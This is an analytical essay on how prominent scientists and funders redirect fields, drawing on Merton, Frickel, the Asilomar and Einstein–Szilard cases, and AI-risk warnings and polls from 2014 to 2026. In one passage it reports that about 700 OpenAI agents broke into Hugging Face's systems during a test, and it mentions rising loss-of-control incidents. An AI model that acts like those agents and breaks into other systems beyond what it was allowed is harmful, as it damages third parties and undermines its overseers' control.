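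These figures don't identify who is worried about a catastrophe, because the safety keywords include "interpretability", "human feedback" and "jailbreaking", which many people work on to make better products. The study also leaves out the forums, preprints and company reports where specialists publish much of their work. It does give some idea of how closely safety authors, broadly defined, work together. Only 23.6% of pairs of these authors were within five steps of each other, and 40.0% within seven, a much looser network than one would expect if a single close-knit group were writing most of the papers.

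## How prominent scientists redirect a field

A field's largest donor or best-known scientist may be able to change what everyone else works on. Finding out whether they did requires estimating their counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened after they acted and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so sociologists have worked out how such influence might spread, and economists have looked for events that come close to an experiment.

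### Five ways influence spreads

Well-known scientists get more recognition than others for the same work. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argued that when a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets too much of the credit. He recalled in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that much of his evidence came from interviews with Nobel laureates, who raised the point repeatedly. He also applied the idea to communication. Scientists can't read everything, so they start with the names they know. A warning from a famous colleague therefore reaches more of them than the same warning from a doctoral student, though they may still disagree with it. This wider reach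 gives conference organisers and journalists a reason to invite the famous colleague again.

Recruitment and training work more slowly. A professor chooses students, teaches them which questions matter and helps them find jobs in which they choose students of their own. Some of this happens outside universities. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, moved into neuroscience in the late 1970s and became the patron of a Californian club for researchers on vision and the mind. *Of the Helmholtz Club, South-Californian seedbed for visual and cognitive neuroscience* treats attending clubs, sitting on boards and lobbying funders as part of doing science, although scientists rarely say much about these in their memoirs.

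Scientists who control money and jobs can favour a topic directly. Applicants notice which proposals succeed and write similar ones. The winners publish, and some later join the panels that judge the next applicants. But money may do little to redirect people without secure jobs. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants would affect their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

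A scientist can also frame a problem so that others can work on it with the skills they already have. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did this for machine-learning researchers. If colleagues can publish on a new problem without learning new methods or accepting a new philosophy, more of them will try it, and their papers make the subject look normal to researchers who come after them.

Finally, networks of experts can carry a view from a field into government. The political scientist Peter Haas called these networks epistemic communities, a term Ahmed and her colleagues later used for AI safety. He defined them in 1992 as networks whose members have recognised expertise, share values and beliefs about causes, judge evidence in the same way and want similar policies. When officials face an unfamiliar technical problem, they ask these experts to explain it, and the explanation makes some policies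 look more sensible than others. If some of the experts then take government posts, their view may survive a change of minister. Haas's best-known case was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean from 1975. He found that countries took stronger measures where marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence in the administration, though those countries may also have differed in other ways, such as how badly pollution affected them.

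### Scientific movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, combined several of these mechanisms. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. Their theory consists of four propositions:

- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scientists are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
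- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members have regular contact with potential recruits, for example in laboratories, departments and conferences.
- Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of others in the field.

In this theory, high status matters mainly at the start, because established scientists can take risks that would end a junior colleague's career. They also have easier access to the resources and recruits that a movement needs later. AI safety fits the theory less well, since Yudkowsky had no standing in academic AI when he began.

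The theory is better at describing movements than at showing what made them succeed. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the theory mostly lists favourable conditions and says little about how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. A movement's funding may also be a result of its success rather than a cause, because funders like to support subjects that are already growing.

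Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel accepted that case studies can't establish general rules and said he would like to see comparisons across disciplines and countries. He named academics who want to change the direction of their field as the most obvious users of his theory. The interview shows that at least one leader in AI safety was interested in how scientific movements grow, but not that he applied the theory or that it worked.

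Frickel also told Muehlhauser that "winning ideas are ideas whose champions strategically organize support for their projects". He thinks good evidence is necessary but not enough. In his example, climate scientists had the data, but their opponents organised first and blocked policy. Calling a group a movement therefore doesn't show whether its claims are right.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

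The strongest evidence that individual scientists shape their fields comes from biomedicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. A death removes a leading scientist at a time usually unrelated to how the field is developing, so it is as close to an experiment as this subject allows.

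To define a star's field, the economists took each paper that the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and used an algorithm from the PubMed database to find other papers with similar content. Each such set of papers was a subfield. The algorithm ignored citations and co-authorship, so it did not favour the star's friends. This produced 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year the star died.

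They then matched these subfields with 31,142 control subfields whose stars were still alive. The papers that defined the matched subfields had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars were within five years of each other in age. The comparison shows how much the number of papers published changed after a star's death, beyond any change in similar subfields whose star was still alive. The counts exclude the stars' own papers.

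| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| All authors | +5.2% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| People who had never written with the star | +8.6% |
| The same people, papers in the top 1% by citations | +37.7% |
| The same people, papers in the bottom quarter by citations | −2.8% (not clearly different from zero) |

Most of the newcomers had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They addressed its main questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere and were less likely to build on the subfield's own papers. So the death changed who worked on the subject and where they got their ideas more than it changed how much was published.

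Outsiders probably stayed away while a star was alive because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Their papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4%, which is not clearly different from zero, after the death of a less-cited one. The stars seem unlikely to have blocked outsiders deliberately. Only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal.

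Some stars may have kept their influence after death. Outsiders published less in subfields where the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels, held more of the funding or often worked with one another. Azoulay and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations because subfields with powerful co-authors may differ in other ways. Several of these patterns could also be due to chance.

These results support the idea that a few people can shape a field, but the effect is moderate and the subfields are tiny. The study also measures how star scientists keep outsiders away, whereas a scientist who warns of a danger wants to attract them. The economists caution against applying their findings to other sciences. They add that control by a few leaders may help a new field by giving researchers shared methods and assumptions to build on.

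### The price of a new topic

Paying established scientists to change topics is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied competitions in which the NIH set money aside for research on chosen subjects, either because Congress had asked for the work or because NIH staff wanted to fill a gap in the agency's funding. Myers measured how similar each competition's aims were to a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

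He found that scientists would need about four times the expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to move one standard deviation further from their previous work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which put the difference at a million dollars a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project of average similarity would be a monkey trial of a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. It would take the fourfold increase to get the virologist to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue one.

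Changing topic is difficult because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than 100,000 dollars, and years of specialised knowledge may lose much of their value. Scientists also have preferences about what they study. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to past work mattered far more than money in their decisions to apply for grants. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

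Moving an established biomedical researcher one such step costs a million dollars a year, so the 409 million dollars that Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety and related work in 2025 would move about 400 of them. AI researchers may cost less to move, because many need no new laboratory. Newcomers should cost even less, because they have no previous topic to abandon, which makes training programmes an efficient way for a funder to change a field.

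The newcomers in the study by Azoulay and colleagues moved without an offer of four times the money. Neither their total output nor the number of NIH grants they won rose, so they were giving up work on other subjects. This suggests that prestige can sometimes redirect researchers more cheaply than grants, although those who moved may have been the ones who found it easiest.

### Four tests of influence

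The design of that study suggests four ways to check whether a prominent person really changed a field.

- **Timing.** The change should begin after the person acts. Before the deaths, publication in the stars' subfields followed the same path as in the control subfields.
- **A comparison group.** The change should be larger than in similar fields or countries that the person did not influence.
- **Persistence.** The change should last longer than the first burst of interest. The effect of a star's death was still growing years later.
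- **Rival causes.** The change should still appear when other explanations don't apply. A dying star might have chosen successors and arranged their funding, for example, but the results were similar when the star had died suddenly.

Historical cases rarely pass all four tests so clearly. Famous warnings are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that somebody acted on. Two of the best-known, from 1939 and 1974, came from small groups of scientists and had different effects.

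### The Einstein–Szilard letter

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and physicists in several countries soon saw that this might allow a chain reaction. Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939. That April, two chemists in Hamburg told the German War Office that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

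Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and asked for faster research and closer contact between the government and physicists. Roosevelt received it on 11 October, and a new government committee on uranium met ten days later.

The timing strongly suggests that the letter led to the committee, but the committee achieved little at first. It provided $6,000 for materials, while the atomic bomb project eventually cost about $2 billion.

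The large increase came after a separate warning. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. A British committee concluded in 1941 that such a bomb could be built. Roosevelt approved a much larger American effort that October, after his scientific adviser Vannevar Bush told him about the British findings.

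As a rough comparison, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all began research on nuclear weapons without a letter from Einstein to their leaders. The discovery of fission had already redirected the field without his signature, and physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission by the end of 1939.

The United States would therefore probably have started a bomb project anyway, perhaps some months later. Even that delay could have mattered, since the war with Japan might have ended before a bomb was ready. The case is evidence against the project having depended on one famous man, but the other cause, British research, also came from a very small group. Without Frisch and Peierls, the British might have taken much longer to see that a bomb was feasible.

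### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a younger scientist, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues developed a simple way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

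In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the NIH to consider guidelines and proposed an international meeting. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976.

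The timing is stronger evidence in this case. By Berg's account, scientists everywhere observed the pause before any accident or law had forced them to stop. The letter also allows a rough comparison because it asked researchers only to be cautious about joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and some of that work continued. If a general loss of interest or money had caused the pause, it should have affected both kinds of work.

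The pause ended after seven months, as intended, and the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, when the feared harm had not appeared. But the NIH committee that oversaw such research lasted for more than four decades, much longer than the original level of alarm.

An official review would probably have happened without Berg, because the conference had already asked for one. Safety rules would probably have followed too, though perhaps later and without a pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of these experiments at universities there, which suggests that politicians would have taken up the subject eventually. But the council acted after three years of public warnings by scientists, and might not have done so without them.

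Berg and his colleagues also influenced which questions people discussed. As the organisers of Asilomar, they concentrated on containing dangerous organisms in the laboratory and left out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Molecular biologists already knew how to contain microbes, so they could act quickly. A group of ethicists or military planners would probably have set a different agenda.

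The closest parallel to the 1974 pause is Szilard's failed request for secrecy, since in both cases scientists asked their rivals to hold back. Berg's group included people who would give up their own experiments, and it had the Academy's support. The NIH funded much of the work in the United States, so American researchers had a practical reason to comply. Szilard had no such institution behind him in early 1939, and he was asking other teams not to publish while they were racing to do so. Einstein's fame later helped him reach the President, but Berg and his colleagues had more influence over the researchers doing the experiments.

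## Whether a few people moved attention to AI risk

Three times since 2014, a few people have warned loudly about catastrophic AI risk and a burst of attention has followed. Each time, AI had also just become more capable or more alarming, so the order of events alone can't show how much of the attention the warnings caused. The four tests of influence (timing, a comparison group, persistence and rival causes) help show this. The answer also depends on whose attention we mean, because a warning can reach one group (the public, governments, AI companies or researchers) without affecting the others.

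### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk in 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. A few weeks later Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute invited several dozen AI researchers and other academics to a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published its letter on research priorities soon afterwards. Musk attended the meeting and announced his gift of 10 million dollars within two weeks.

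The grants are the easiest effect to trace. Almost 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about 7 million dollars to 37 of them. The largest grant, 1.5 million dollars, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. Other grants went to Russell for work on machines that learn what people value, Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University for work on robots that explain their decisions, and Percy Liang at Stanford for work on systems that detect when they are about to fail. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received 50,000 dollars to study human oversight. A similar sum went to AI Impacts, which later ran the surveys of AI researchers.

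Several of these people were already paying attention to AI risk. Bostrom and Christiano had worked on it for years, and Russell had spoken about it in public in 2013, before the book appeared. Veloso and Liang were closer to newcomers, but their topics would interest many engineers who do not fear a catastrophe. Veloso later left to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan. The average grant was about $190,000 over up to three years. If AI researchers are anything like the biomedical scientists Myers studied, that is far too little to persuade them to change subjects permanently.

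Musk's gift probably mattered more because Open Philanthropy added 1.2 million dollars for technical safety to the same competition in 2015, so that the institute could fund more of the applicants. The foundation's grants grew quickly after that, and under its new name it is still the field's largest funder. This effect has clearly lasted, but it is less clear that Musk's gift caused it. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and might have come back to the subject anyway.

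In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI. If the book contributed to that decision, its largest effect may have been to speed up the technology it warned about. DeepMind's founders were already concerned about AI risk and had asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in January 2014, six months before the book came out.

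Governments hardly reacted. In October 2016 a White House report on AI concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. In 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked them to regulate it before it was too late, but no federal law followed.

Newspapers had started writing more about AI well before 2014. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of New York Times articles and found that coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009, and that worries about losing control of it had grown more recently. Neural networks had begun to beat older methods at recognising images in 2012, and the large technology companies were buying AI start-ups. So Bostrom, Hawking and Musk didn't create the press's interest in AI, though they may have made the coverage more fearful.

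There is no good evidence that they changed many researchers' minds. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8% before the book was published. AI Impacts asked a different question of a different sample in 2016, so the two surveys can't show a trend.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Bengio signed the pause letter that March, and in May he published an essay on how AI systems might escape human control. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had long thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed this.

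Both men said that the new language models had changed their minds. If ChatGPT alarmed Hinton, it could also have alarmed ministers and journalists in the same months without his influence. This makes it unusually hard to rule out the models themselves as the cause of the growing attention to AI risk.

The American public did not become more worried after Hinton spoke. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter and before Hinton's departure, the polling company YouGov found that 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov had changed the wording and sample since an earlier poll to avoid leading people towards a gloomy answer, and got almost the same result. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. YouGov (2023) asked about AI again in November, and YouGov (2025) reported two later rounds.

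| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

With samples of one or two thousand people, a fall from 46% to 43% may be due to chance, but the surveys would have detected a large rise. The series starts too late to show whether ChatGPT or the pause letter had already raised concern. The question is also ambiguous, since people may be "very concerned" about extinction because it would be terrible, even if they think it is very unlikely.

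Governments reacted, and the dates in Britain help show how much Hinton influenced them. On 24 April, a week before his departure became public, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. He therefore had nothing to do with the money, but the warnings may have affected how the government used it. In April ministers talked mainly about building British AI capability and using it safely. In late May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, discussed risks including "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. He also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead the taskforce. Before Hinton spoke, Hogarth had published a newspaper essay calling for AI companies to slow down. By early November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities,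 and the United States had announced its own institute.

A rough comparison of Britain with France suggests that neither the warnings nor ChatGPT was enough on its own. French ministers had seen the same technology and heard the same scientists, but in November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the European Union's new AI law should have developers of the most capable models follow codes of conduct rather than binding rules. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. Britain had DeepMind, but its prime minister also wanted to host a summit.

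Some of the effect on governments lasted. Bengio advised the British taskforce and then chaired an international scientific report that the summit had commissioned, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Haas had described this route into government. The British institute survived a change of government in 2024. But in 2025 both countries took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. That February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

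None of the leading developers paused training, though the letter had asked them to. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had at the time to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders had left. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and DeepMind later wrote similar ones. These policies have lasted longer than the team, but people who had worried about the risk for years founded Anthropic in 2021, so it would probably have written its policy without Hinton's influence.

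Researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% in the AI Impacts survey of 2022 and still 5% in October 2023, five months after Hinton's departure. Researchers had not ignored ChatGPT, since they now expected faster progress. Between the two surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the risk rose to 10% only in December 2024, which is late for an effect of what Hinton said in May 2023, although influence can be slow.

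The number of specialists working on the risk grew between 2022 and 2025, even though the typical researcher did not think a catastrophe had become more likely. Hinton or Bengio probably influenced some of the new specialists, but new institutes and grants also gave them jobs and funding.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. By 10 September Hinton and Christiano had backed the warning. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic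 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two days later Amodei published an essay that called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Musk and Altman endorsed it.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views within days. He considers such predictions irresponsible and expects them to produce a loud, moralizing movement against AI research, so he has no reason to flatter Coxon.

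Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon, so fame does not explain the response. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superintelligence team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Newspapers covered his statement, but the heads of rival companies did not call for a slowdown. Coxon had far more effect, despite being less senior than Leike. Coxon's accusation was starker, but much of the difference is probably due to events since Leike's resignation.

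That summer, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The Los Angeles Times described a sharp rise in such loss-of-control incidents in 2026. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Anyone who followed the news that week had several reasons to think that AI was becoming powerful and hard to control.

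Some people had expected that only events would change public opinion. Before September 2026, in a discussion of a poll for The Argument, an online magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the danger of AI matter more to voters, and worried that the answer was "a crisis". His worry fits what happened fairly well, although the agents' attack had been public since July and Coxon's resignation was the larger story. The incidents may have made people ready to believe a warning they would otherwise have ignored.

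### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, or 63% in total. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

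The poll took place within a week of the warnings, but Politico had no earlier round to compare it with. Other polls had already asked similar questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, and WIOD's *Poll* (2023) describes one from August 2023. After the warnings, Quinnipiac University asked Americans another version of the question (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

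| Poll | What it asked about AI | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Whether it could someday threaten humanity's existence | Yes | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| October 2025 | How likely it was to destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk was that it would destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
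| Published 30 September 2026 | How concerned people were that future systems could threaten human survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

In this table, fear falls by more than 20 points in two years and then rises by 20 points in one. Differences in wording are a much more likely explanation than real changes in opinion. It is easier to agree that something "could someday" happen than to call it likely. A person who puts the chance at 10% might well call that a moderate risk, but would not call the event "somewhat likely". So the ten-point difference between October 2025 and the Politico poll can't be used to measure what Coxon and Hubinger achieved.

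Questions that pollsters repeated word for word are better evidence, and the results are mixed. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, "little changed" from March. That question is about daily life, though, and many people were already uneasy before the warnings. In March, 80% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI in general (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

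YouGov asked again about the end of the human race in September 2026. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed, that would raise the national figure by about five points. The two polls were three years apart, so some of the rise may have come before the warnings. An earlier YouGov poll, which asked about "a technology" without mentioning AI, had already found Democrats more worried than Republicans, by 46% to 37%.

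Both groups had heard the same news, so the warnings alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Trump dismissed the fears, while the best-known politician to take them up, Sanders, is on the left. People may have been influenced more by politicians they trust than by the scientists. Even so, 60% of Trump's voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

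Other polls found more movement. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* draws on a survey from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain. In an Opinium poll for LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four Britons had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though the great majority of these had only cut down. This is the only one of the polls to ask what people did, and it relies on their own account. The companies' usage records would be a better test.

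Support for a slowdown also depends on the choices that a poll offers. Politico's respondents could choose between pausing development (48%) and continuing it (31%), and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 22% did not know. When Quinnipiac also offered a slower pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Among Politico's respondents, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

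Many Americans seem to have found AI executives' warnings sincere without trusting the executives who gave them. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and 26% called the warnings marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

Politico asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, so concern was not limited to the country where the companies are. But news of the warnings had reached all six countries, so none can serve as a comparison group.

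### What companies and governments did, and what lasted

Several of the responses that people connect with Coxon began before he resigned. OpenAI paused training of a powerful model in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In an open letter the same month, Sanders asked the companies to stop development, and he then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In the week of the resignation, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws, one on independent organisations that check AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors. The state legislature had passed both before anyone outside Anthropic knew that Coxon was leaving. Judged by timing, the summer's incidents or longer campaigns explain all of these responses better than his resignation does.

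Amodei's essay came after the resignation, and The Blaze wrote that the warnings had prompted it. But Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so Coxon can at most have affected when he wrote the essay and how many people paid attention. Altman's and Musk's endorsements are harder to explain without the public alarm, because both run rival companies and had something to lose by agreeing. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. The same article says the essay may be hard to act on, because a joint slowdown by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might break American competition law.

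Governments responded differently. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced talks with the leading AI companies and international work on testing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that cooperation on AI would be central to his country's leadership of the G20 in 2027. In Washington, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded mandatory safeguards and testing, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported. Trump, however, called the talk of AI getting out of control a conspiracy and argued that slowing down would help China, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. On 19 September he said he would create an AI force. The heads of three of the largest American AI companies had just agreed on the need to slow down, but they did not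 persuade Trump, who alone could have made it national policy.

By December only three months had passed, which is very little time to judge what will last. The two California laws should last longest because repealing them would take another vote, but Coxon had no part in them. Promises of talks and summits are easier to drop. The subject was still in the news in November, when Sandle wrote about the Cybernews poll of researchers. None of the public polls described here ran later than September, so we can't tell from them whether the public was still alarmed in December.

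The largest gap in the evidence is about researchers' views. The last AI Impacts survey collected its answers in December 2024, and the small Cybernews poll had no earlier round for comparison. If the next large survey finds a higher median, that alone won't show how much of the rise came from what Coxon and Hinton said and how much from what the agents did.

### One talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a smaller study from March 2026, measured opinions immediately before and after a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book, answered a moderator's questions and objections for 35, and took questions from the audience for another 13. He and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, wrote the paper, so Soares was measuring the effect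 of his own talk.

About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in both questionnaires. Each of the 89 chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that the companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range before the event to the 60% to 80% range afterwards, but 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The average rose by only 6.4 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

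The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

In the last row, two people lowered their estimates and none of the ten became more worried. Two people are too few to be evidence that experts generally become less worried when they hear the case.

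This audience was already very concerned. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov put the same sentence to American voters in 2023, 70% agreed. People who go to an evening lecture about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may also be unusually willing to be persuaded.

Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise across everyone would have been about 4.4 points. Some of those who stayed may have felt expected to give a higher number, although the questionnaires were anonymous. The study had no control group, and without a later follow-up it can't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later. It suggests that an hour with a committed speaker can moderately change the views of interested newcomers, which is a much smaller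 effect than redirecting a field.

### Famous people who changed little

Studying only the warnings that made news exaggerates the influence of famous people. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The sceptical scientists had wanted this result, but it would be hard to show that they influenced him more than the companies, which had money and jobs in the state. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

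Sceptics have also failed to get their way. Meta set up a laboratory in 2025 with superintelligence as its stated goal and put someone other than LeCun, then its employee, in charge, despite his doubts about large language models. Public dismissals of the danger by LeCun, Ng and Etzioni did not lower AI researchers' estimates of it either.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, have not persuaded one another about AI risk. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s and with Bengio in the 1990s. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have said that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun has continued to say that it won't. All three have prestige, and each has had ample opportunity to hear the others' reasons. Prestigious scientists may mainly persuade people whose views are not yet settled. That would also fit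 the Harvard audience, in which the newcomers changed their views and the self-described experts mostly kept theirs.

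## Whether concentration makes the concern less reliable

People who work on catastrophic AI risk think it much more likely than most AI researchers do. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and nobody gave less than 5%. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 1% or less. A random sample of 59 of those researchers would have included about 15 who gave 1% or less.

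The two medians are only roughly comparable. The summit question covered only the years to 2100, while the main AI Impacts question had no end date, so the summit figure should be lower, all else equal. But the summit question did not require AI to be the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, and another thought disempowerment might not be bad in itself. The 59 also include only respondents who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

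### Selection and knowledge

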